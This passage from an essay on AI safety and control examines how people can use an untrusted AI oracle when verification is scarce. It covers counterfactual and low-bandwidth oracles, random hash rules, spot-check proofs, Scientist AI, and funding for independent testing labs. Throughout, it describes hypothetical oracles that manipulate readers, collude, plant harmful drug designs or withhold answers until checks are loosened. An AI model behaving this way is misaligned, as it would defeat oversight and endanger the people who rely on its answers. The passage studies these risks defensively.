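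Fischer replied that the researchers could prevent this by keeping the oracle offline and running the plan on a different machine. He also thought accidents and human hackers are much easier to guard against than a superintelligent adversary. Gwern answered that people had connected AI systems to the internet anyway, and that an oracle with only slightly harmful goals could cause the same leak by always recommending the database with the weaker default security. Each recommendation would look reasonable because both databases are respectable choices.

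Drug developers already face hidden harms in molecules that people design, and a neutral oracle need not make the problem worse. But if thousands of molecules would pass the same tests, an oracle with harmful goals could make it worse by picking one whose harm those tests don't cover.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Several proposals try to make an oracle's answers safer to use without a test of each one. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It handles each question as follows:

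1. The oracle gives an answer.
2. In most cases, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer.
3. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automated process waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how accurate the answer was.

The oracle is rewarded only when no one reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers and does best by answering as accurately as it can.

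The reward also has to encourage honesty about uncertainty. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *proper scoring rule*, under which an oracle expects the best score when it reports what it believes. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the square of the error. Suppose the oracle believes a drug has a 70% chance of passing a test, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its expected penalty is 0.21 if it answers 0.7, but 0.25 if it exaggerates and answers 0.9.

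Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that people can get useful answers about whether a medical treatment works only if they test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is hidden. The automated process must also be secure against manipulation. Because the reward depends only on the outcome people chose to measure, the oracle has no incentive to report a side effect that nobody asked about.

The oracle is also limited because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose earnings depended partly on published predictions. If a company would otherwise have earned 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. This limitation matters less in drug testing, because a molecule binds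 its target equally well whether or not anyone has read a prediction.

### Restricting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. People read every answer, act on it and reward the oracle according to the result.

Individually safe answers can combine into a dangerous message. Suppose people think any five-bit message (a choice among 32 options) is safe, but they need a choice among 1,024. They could get five bits from each of two oracles, but the oracles might collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can ask in parts, verifying each answer before asking for the next. If each check took three weeks, verifying both parts would take six weeks.

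Judging an answer can also be expensive. To reward an oracle for picking a promising research project, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both its choice and a project picked at random, then comparing the two, which would mean paying for two projects to check one answer.

The restriction also rules out much of what laboratories want from an oracle. Specifying a protein of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, takes about 432 bits. A five-bit oracle could only choose among 32 proteins that somebody else had designed.

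Fischer's method in *How to safely use an optimizer* allows long answers but excludes most of them at random. People pick a random rule that only one possible answer in m satisfies, and the oracle must find an answer that solves the problem and satisfies the rule. The rule can be a condition on the answer's hash, a short code computed from its text.

For example, suppose a trillion answers would solve a problem and a million of those are dangerous. If m is a billion, the chance that any dangerous answer satisfies the rule is at most one in 1,000. About 1,000 of the trillion answers should satisfy the rule, and the chance that none does is less than one in 1,000.

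A computer can check the rule instantly, but people still have to check that the answer solves the problem. That might mean running another program for software, but for a drug it means the same slow test as before. Fischer's method therefore protects against deliberate harm without reducing v.

It also depends on unknown numbers. Fischer argues that dangerous answers are rare because an oracle would have to construct them carefully to achieve a different goal. If Gwern is right that ordinary plans often leave out a vital precaution, a large share of the trillion could be dangerous, and no value of m would help. The oracle might also return no answer, which would tempt people to relax the rule. Fischer warns that a deceptive oracle could withhold answers until people had relaxed the rule enough to let a dangerous one through.

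### Spot checks on a long argument

Some answers take a lot of work to verify because they combine thousands of smaller judgements. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks questions that should expose the claim if it is false. AI safety researchers have mostly studied *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that this requires two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. They prove that a single untrusted system can be enough in some cases.

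Suppose an AI concludes that a long contract is sound by combining 10,000 judgements about individual passages, and a human expert could check any one of them. The conclusion is *robust* if it would stay the same with up to 1% of the judgements wrong. In one version of the method, the AI first publishes a hash of all its judgements, so that it can't change them later. It then gives a cryptographic proof that the conclusion follows from them. The verifier then picks 200 judgements at random and asks the expert to check those.

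If more than 1% of the judgements were wrong, all 200 checks would pass at most 13% of the time. With 400 checks, this falls to about 2%. The number of checks needed depends on how robust the conclusion is, not on the length of the contract, so a contract with a million judgements would take no more of the expert's time.

Other researchers have proved that no method of this kind works for every computation. If a single wrong judgement can change the conclusion, the verifier has to check every judgement. This is often true of claims about safety. An error in one patient's record could make a claim that a drug killed nobody wrong, whereas a claim that the drug lowers blood pressure on average could still be correct with errors in 1% of the records.

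Chen and colleagues also show that one random check can be enough if the outside information follows a low-degree polynomial, a type of mathematical formula. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000, for example, can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so checking one point chosen at random from a trillion would almost certainly reveal a difference. Laboratory results don't generally have this structure.

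These are mathematical results, and Chen and colleagues have not yet tried the methods on real tasks. The verifier also needs a description of the computation the AI is supposed to carry out. This excludes tasks that people don't know how to do, which may be the ones where an oracle would help most.

### An oracle without goals

Bengio wants to build an oracle that has no goals, so that it has no reason to mislead. He calls this design *Scientist AI*. In July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, from LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, announced a formal safety case for it.

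*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a company claims in a press release that a drug is safe, the data record that the company made the claim, and the system estimates whether the drug is safe. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. A separate program, the guardrail, uses the system to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

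The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

Systems can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous system would be at most one in a billion.

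Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They give the example of a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements, each of which 1% of systems would make. If the errors were independent, only one system in 10^20,000 would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single flaw in a neural network could easily cause thousands of related errors, so R could be far larger than this.

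Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues say that a search for dangerous systems could disprove the claim that they are rare, but could not prove it. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a system's answers whether its training met their formal requirement. People would therefore have to verify the training process itself, though they could do this once for each system instead of once for each answer.

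The guarantee covers deliberate deception but not honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If nobody has measured whether a type of molecule harms the liver, an honest system should report that it is uncertain, and somebody would still have to run the experiment. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. If that is right, a record of correct answers would be much better evidence, because strategic behavior by the oracle would no longer be a likely explanation for it.

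Small risks could also add up over many answers. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, where an increase of 0.01 multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.01. If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million risk into a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers. With a budget of 1, the system could release only 100 answers that each added 0.01, so the risk budget would limit its use much as verification capacity does. Answers that added no risk would not use up the budget, if the system could measure risk correctly.

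Scientist AI is still a research programme. The safety case sets requirements for separating facts from claims but doesn't give a finished method. Wiblin notes that critics doubt Scientist AI would be as sound in practice as in theory, and that it may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, while building a system as capable as the leading ones would cost billions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification.

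### A thousand drug designs and 20 tests

Suppose an oracle offers 1,000 drug designs, a quarter of which work, and a laboratory can fully test 20 a year. If the laboratory uses only designs that pass, it can use at most 20 a year and should expect about five.

If all the designs are for the same disease, testing 20 may be enough. The chance that at least one of the 20 works is 99.7%, and patients may need only one or two good drugs. If each design is for a different disease, the laboratory will find drugs for about five diseases and leave about 245 working drugs untested. The same limit on the number of answers therefore does far more harm in the second case.

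The laboratory also has to decide which 20 designs to test. If the oracle is honest, its top-ranked designs are more likely to work, but an oracle with harmful goals could put a harmful design among them. Suppose the safety tests miss a hidden harm 30% of the time, and that harmful designs otherwise work as drugs. The table shows the chance that at least one harmful design passes. The last column assumes that the oracle's ranking is unrelated to harm.

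| Designs tested | The oracle plants one harmful design near the top | 50 of the 1,000 designs are harmful by accident |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle's top 20 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.6% | 26% |

Choosing at random, as Fischer's random rule does, makes it much harder for the oracle to steer the laboratory towards a particular design. It does not protect against accidental harms that are common throughout the list, for which the laboratory needs better safety tests. If the tests missed only 5% of hidden harms, the 26% would fall to about 5%.

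The laboratory could get more information from its 20 tests by using a counterfactual oracle. It would ask the oracle to predict the test result for each of the 1,000 designs and hide 2% of the predictions at random. It would then test the 20 or so designs whose predictions were hidden and use the results to reward the oracle. Scientists could read the other 980 predictions knowing that the oracle had no incentive to manipulate them. The predictions would help the laboratory choose next year's tests but would not justify giving an untested drug to a patient.

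Testing an answer also means acting on it before it is verified, because somebody has to make the molecule first. A few milligrams of an ordinary drug candidate in a sealed tube can do little harm. If the oracle had designed 1,000 viruses for gene therapy, making even one could be dangerous. The laboratory would need strict containment before its first test, which would raise v and might reduce the 20 tests to a few.

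### The limit that survives

V/v is not a general limit on how much people can safely use an oracle. They can act on large numbers of proofs and low-stakes suggestions, and a single verified answer can be useful millions of times. If n₁ is the number of answers of one kind that people act on and v₁ is the cost of verifying each, a better version of the limit is

n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + … ≤ V

where v is close to zero for some kinds of answer and very large for others.

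People can safely act on no more of an oracle's new answers than they can test if those answers could do serious harm, only slow physical tests can reveal that harm, and nobody can show that the oracle is honest. A more capable oracle can help by supplying better candidates or cheaper tests, but extra candidates alone don't raise this limit. Even tested answers may be unsafe, because the tests may miss a harm that nobody thought to look for.

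The limit also doesn't stop anyone from using more answers than they can verify, and Catalini and colleagues expect economic pressure to lead firms to do so.

Good evidence that an oracle is honest would relax the limit for many uses. An organisation could then test a random sample of answers and rely on the rest where some mistakes would be acceptable. It would still need to test each new drug before giving it to patients, because an honest oracle can be wrong.

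## The case for expanding independent verification capacity

As long as nobody can show that an oracle is honest, people who want to use more of its high-stakes answers have to test more of them. The case for paying for extra tests as a safety measure has four steps:

1. More laboratories make tests cheaper and shorten the queues for them.
2. When testing costs less, fewer organisations gain by skipping it.
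3. People can then act on more AI answers that have passed a test.
4. If the testers have no stake in the answer, they are more likely to find and report its faults.

The coating company from the earlier example skipped a durability test that would have saved only $80,000 and cost $110,000, with $50,000 for the test and $60,000 for the delay. If a shared laboratory cut the price of the test to $40,000 and halved the wait, the total cost would fall to $70,000, and the company would run the test.

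A little spare capacity can shorten a queue a lot. Suppose requests arrive at random and fill 95% of a laboratory's time, and a test takes a day on average but varies in length. Under the standard formula for such a queue, a sample waits 19 days on average. If the laboratory works 10% faster, the wait falls to about six days. But shorter queues may attract more AI candidates, which could soon fill the spare time. The laboratory would then have to ration its tests, for example by first running those whose results somebody is about to act on.

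Extra verification capacity will not by itself persuade a company to test its claims if it gains more from an announcement than it would lose from a failure. Such a company would skip even a free test, so a regulator, journal or customer would have to insist on one. Extra capacity makes that easier, since few regulators would demand a test with a two-year queue.

The third step assumes that the new capacity goes to verification. The V/v limit implies that doubling V doubles the number of high-stakes answers that people can check. New laboratories add nothing to that number if they spend all their time searching for candidates of their own.

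### Safety and productivity

Catalini and colleagues come close to making this a safety argument, since they treat the ability to audit AI's work as a limit on using it safely. But they mainly discuss human checking across the whole economy, not laboratories.

Most people who call for more laboratories want faster science. Google DeepMind asks governments to open public facilities to researchers who need to test AI's predictions. *AI Scientist*, which describes projects that the UK research agency ARIA supports, also identifies physical testing as the new bottleneck. *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), bases its case on industrial and military competition.

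*Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* explains why markets may supply too few expensive instruments. An advanced microscope can cost tens of millions of dollars, and no single university would use it enough to justify the purchase, even though each extra use costs little. Publicly funding instruments is also less risky than funding one hypothesis, because the same microscope can test many. Both points apply equally to safety.

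The two arguments differ over how to use the instruments. Suppose a laboratory has tested 1,000 candidates, 50 have passed, and it has capacity for 100 more tests. It should test 100 new candidates if the aim is to find more good ones, but if the aim is to protect the people who will use the 50, it should test each of those twice more, by different methods. More money for science therefore doesn't automatically improve safety.

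### What independence requires

A tester can be independent in four ways. Separate ownership means the tester's employer doesn't profit if the answer is right. Separate funding means the tester doesn't risk losing a customer or a grant by reporting a failure. Separate instruments protect against shared measurement faults, and separate analysis protects against shared assumptions, such as the A-Lab's assumption that metals in a crystal keep fixed positions.

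| Tester | Ownership | Funding | Instruments | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company's own laboratory | Not separate | Not separate | Usually not separate | Usually not separate |
| Contract testing firm | Separate | The AI company usually pays | Separate | Separate if the firm interprets its own data |
| Public facility | Separate | Mostly public, sometimes with company support | Separate | Often done by whoever brought the sample |
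| University group | Separate | Grants, some from AI companies | Usually separate | Separate unless the group relies on the company's AI |

Company laboratories are convenient for early tests because their staff know the candidates and can start immediately. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that the two companies both invented and confirmed the process in 31 days. Both benefit if it works, so their confirmation is not independent verification, though it is a good reason for another laboratory to try the process.

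Contract firms such as Adaptyv and Twist own their instruments and have a reputation to protect, but they also want repeat business. The customer can reduce this conflict of interest by paying in advance regardless of the result, agreeing on the analysis before testing starts, and letting the firm publish failures.

Public facilities have weaker commercial ties, but some still have them. The Department of Energy reports that partners have promised more than $800 million in support, including computing, AI models and direct funding, for the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for using AI in science. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) announces a $40 million commitment from Google. If a national laboratory used a company's model to analyse an answer from that company's AI, the analysis could repeat the original error.

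Companies can contribute more to a laboratory than the government does. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, not to check the two companies' answers, but if it ever had to check them, its staff would be evaluating their own suppliers.

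University groups can usually publish what they find, but they too may depend on the company whose AI they are testing. Google DeepMind pays independent scientists to run laboratory tests of hypotheses developed with its agents, and gives them access to Co-Scientist. Google's *Gemini for Science* says the company is working with more than 100 institutions to validate its tools. These scientists have reason to be careful because their own reputations are at stake. But they also have reason to want a positive result, since they may hope for another grant and a working drug makes a better paper than a failed one.

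Sharing even one element can undo much of the benefit of independent verification. Two laboratories that use the same faulty software can both accept the same false claims, as can AI judges that make the same mistakes.

The choice between a few central facilities and many small ones also affects independence. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, point out that central facilities could set common standards for data quality, while a scattered network would need much more effort and regular checks to stay trustworthy. Common standards make results easier to compare, but a flaw in the standard method would affect every laboratory. A network meant for verification should therefore keep some laboratories that use different methods.

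### Programmes under way

The largest public investment specifically in automated laboratories is in the United States. In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that scientists could program remotely. In July 2026 it announced $380 million over four years for 20 teams. Penn State leads one of them, with $20 million and 21 industry and institutional partners. Boston University, which also received $20 million, describes a network that will run experiments for researchers across the country (Boston University, 2026).

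The Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding more than $20 million to make the network's data open and its results easier to reproduce. That is about 5% of the combined funding, and it is the part most relevant to the safety case. The rest could also pay for independent checks, but NSF's stated purpose is to speed up discovery.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, covers much more than laboratories. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reports that the first awards, made a month later, included 14 projects in robotics, automated laboratories and the control of large experiments. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announces 278 more, 168 of them led by universities and 19 by companies. Skinner (2026) reports that these will share up to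 $5 billion. The largest project will spend $60 million over three years on nuclear energy, so the $5 billion is not a budget for testing AI's answers. When the department announced the projects in July, it still had to negotiate the awards and could withdraw any of them.

A much smaller part of the Department of Energy's work deals directly with whether robots' results can be trusted. *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) names four projects, chosen in October. One, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, will study when a robot's work is scientifically valid as well as mechanically successful, and will build a catalogue of verified failures. Another, led by Oak Ridge, will develop evaluations that others can rerun. In its call for these projects, *Robotics and Automation Testbeds for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, the department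 expected to spend $30 million in total, but $28 million of that depends on future budgets.

The UK Sovereign AI Unit's *Sovereign AI Open Call* (2025) invited teams building automated laboratories to describe the support they needed, but offered no funding. It closed on 19 December 2025. In April 2026, the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* offered £9 million in its first round for datasets and automated laboratories, with applications closing in June. A larger programme of up to £160 million still needed approval.

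The UK grants pay up to the full cost of a project that gives everyone open access, but normally no more than half the cost of a commercial one. They cover building and starting up a laboratory but not its routine running costs. That is a serious gap for verification, because a laboratory that checks other people's claims must pay for staff and materials every year and may have nothing to sell.

*The Francis Crick Institute and DeepMind join forces to apply machine learning* (Denyer, 2022) announced Google DeepMind's laboratory at the Crick in London in July 2022, with protein design and genomics among its subjects. The company has since set up the laboratory and now presents such partnerships as one way to relieve the shortage of tests. It does not say how much money it has put into the laboratory or its grants to outside scientists. Capacity's *Google DeepMind to build first automated research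 lab in UK* (2025) describes a separate laboratory that the company planned to open in 2026.

In August 2025, before most of these awards, the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that the White House organise a national consortium for self-driving laboratories and that the Department of Energy spend $80 million on them at its national laboratories. It also asked the government to speed up two existing programmes, one of $40 million for catalysts and one of $100 million for semiconductor materials. At the time, IFP said that Canada had invested over $500 million, while the department had no dedicated funding for national laboratories to expand this work. The Genesis Mission's robotics projects have since filled part of that gap.

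### Dangerous experiments and physical reach

A laboratory equipped to test medicines can often test poisons too. Connecting the laboratory to an AI also lets the AI act on the physical world, which restricting an AI to answering questions was supposed to prevent. NSF wants outside users to be able to run their own AI-enabled procedures on its network, so these concerns apply to a programme that is already funded.

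Google has connected AI agents to a liquid-handling robot. The agents design molecules, plan experiments, read the results and revise the next round, according to Zhang Mengran's October 2026 report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. Software tracks the robot's arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips, and checks for collisions or mismatched containers before the robot moves. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system appeared to find a better molecule, but controls showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target.

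Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. The software's checks protect well against spills and crashes, but preventing a dangerous experiment depends mainly on the human reviewers, and a laboratory in a hurry might be tempted to cut their work.

Developers can also screen requests. Google DeepMind (2026) had Co-Scientist evaluated for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and added classifiers that flag unethical research goals. Screening helps against a user who asks for something harmful, but it protects less well against an AI that hides a harmful purpose in a reasonable request, and not at all against a user who turns to a different AI.

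A laboratory that only checks answers can be much safer than one that makes discoveries. It could offer a fixed list of assays, have a person approve each sample, and give the AI under test no control over its instruments. It would lose the speed of a closed loop, but checking a claim seldom needs one. Some risk would remain when making the sample is dangerous, as with a new virus.

The harder problem is that test results help people build powerful technologies faster, even when each experiment is harmless. The Institute for Progress mentions hypersonic missiles and advanced semiconductors among its reasons for funding materials research, and better semiconductors would also speed up AI. A funder concerned with safety can avoid such fields but can't stop governments from putting them first.

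### Tests that predict the wrong thing

Running more tests adds little if the tests poorly predict the outcome that matters. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a slightly better test often helps more than running ten times as many tests. Suppose ten out of 100 new drugs are harmful and a safety assay can detect three of the ten. Ten laboratories that all run this assay perfectly will still miss the other seven, while a single laboratory with an assay that detects eight will miss only two.

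Automation can add to the pressure to skip checks by favouring whatever is quick to measure. Canty and colleagues note that some properties of a material take seconds to measure, while others, such as its stability in air, can take years. Quick substitutes for slow measurements can fail on unfamiliar materials, so a laboratory has to keep checking the substitutes against new data.

Many false announcements make a narrow claim, such as that a laboratory has made a particular compound, and existing instruments can often check it. For broader claims, a programme could spend part of its budget on running the slow measurement on a random sample, to learn how good its quick tests are. Better instruments can also reduce the number of measurements needed, since one with half the random error of a cheaper instrument achieves in a single measurement the precision that the cheaper one reaches by averaging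 four.

The objection mostly stands, though, for the claim that a drug is safe over many years, because robots can't shorten the years needed to test it. This is the kind of claim people worry about most with an untrusted oracle.

### Keeping up with AI

AI's output may also grow faster than any network of laboratories can. Suppose laboratories can now test 10% of the candidates AI proposes, their capacity grows by 40% a year, and the number of candidates doubles every year. After five years they would test only 1.7% of candidates, while running more than five times as many tests as now.

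An independent verification network can protect safety without testing every candidate that AI proposes. It has to keep up with the high-stakes answers that people act on, and their number is limited because acting on a new drug or material usually takes factories, staff and money. Astronomers and particle physicists already have more hypotheses than they can test. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* describes how they meet periodically to agree on which telescopes and accelerators would test the most promising ones.

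This answer is weaker if AI also helps people act on its proposals faster. A company with automated factories could put hundreds of new materials on sale in a year. If rules required each material to be tested before sale, the company could sell new materials only as fast as laboratories could test them, and it would have a strong reason to lobby against the rules.

### Proofs, and tests of the AI itself

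The same money might do more for safety if it were spent on mathematics. Formal proofs could provide much stronger guarantees about software than any number of tests. They could also help laboratories, for example by showing that a robot's control program will never let the temperature exceed a set limit.

Practical questions are hard to turn into mathematical ones. A proof about a drug, for example, would rest on assumptions about the body that somebody would have to test in a laboratory. Theoretical work can still be a good investment if it leads to AI systems whose honesty people can establish, because that would make thousands of answers more trustworthy at once.

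Testing the AI systems themselves offers a similar advantage. The UK government is giving an additional £120 million to its AI Security Institute, which tests new AI systems for dangerous abilities and other risks. The additional funding is more than 13 times the first round of UK grants for datasets and automated laboratories. Such tests could show that a system deceives people, in which case nobody should rely on its untested answers, but they can't show whether a particular drug works.

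Governments and companies already pay for laboratories to speed up science, so a safety funder's money would add little to the total. It could make more difference if spent on work that is neglected when the goal is speed, such as retesting answers that have already passed, publishing failures and keeping a second method available.

### Evidence that would rank the options

Nobody has measured how much any of these options improves safety. Researchers could compare the four kinds of tester by sending each kind the same mixture of true and false claims, with samples, without revealing which were which. A hundred false claims for each kind would usually be enough to tell testers who catch 80% of them from testers who catch 60%. If contract firms did as well as university groups, separate funding would matter less than it seems to.

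A lottery for laboratory access could show whether extra capacity leads teams to do more testing. If a new laboratory has more suitable applicants than it can serve, it could choose among them at random and later compare how many of the accepted and rejected teams tested their AI's answers before acting on them. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take about 100 teams in each group. No rise would suggest that the teams lack a reason to test, and that rules would help more than extra capacity.

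Funders also need to know what it costs to catch an error. If NSF's network spent 5% of its $95 million a year on independent checks at $20,000 each, it could check nearly 240 claims. If a fifth of those were false and the checks caught 80% of the false ones, the network would expose 38 false claims a year, at a cost of $125,000 each. If people would have acted on only ten of the 38, preventing each harmful mistake would cost $475,000, which is a low price for stopping a dangerous drug but a high one for stopping a disappointing paint. Every figure here except the budget is an assumption, but funders could measure most of them in a trial year.

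Knowing where AI's answers are weakest would also help. ARIA gives each of its nine-month projects two challenges, one that the AI should solve and one where it will probably struggle. If the organisers publish the failures in full, other laboratories could direct their tests to similar problems.

The risks need measuring too. Trusted testers could place disguised orders for harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials and count how many a laboratory accepts. If it accepts many, the laboratory should improve its screening before it expands.

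To test how much formal methods could help, mathematicians and scientists could take 100 AI answers that people want to act on and try to write each as a statement that a proof checker could assess. If they succeeded with 40, and experts agreed that the statements captured the real question, proofs would deserve a large share of the money for verification. If they succeeded with only two, nearly all the answers would still need a laboratory experiment or some other real-world test.
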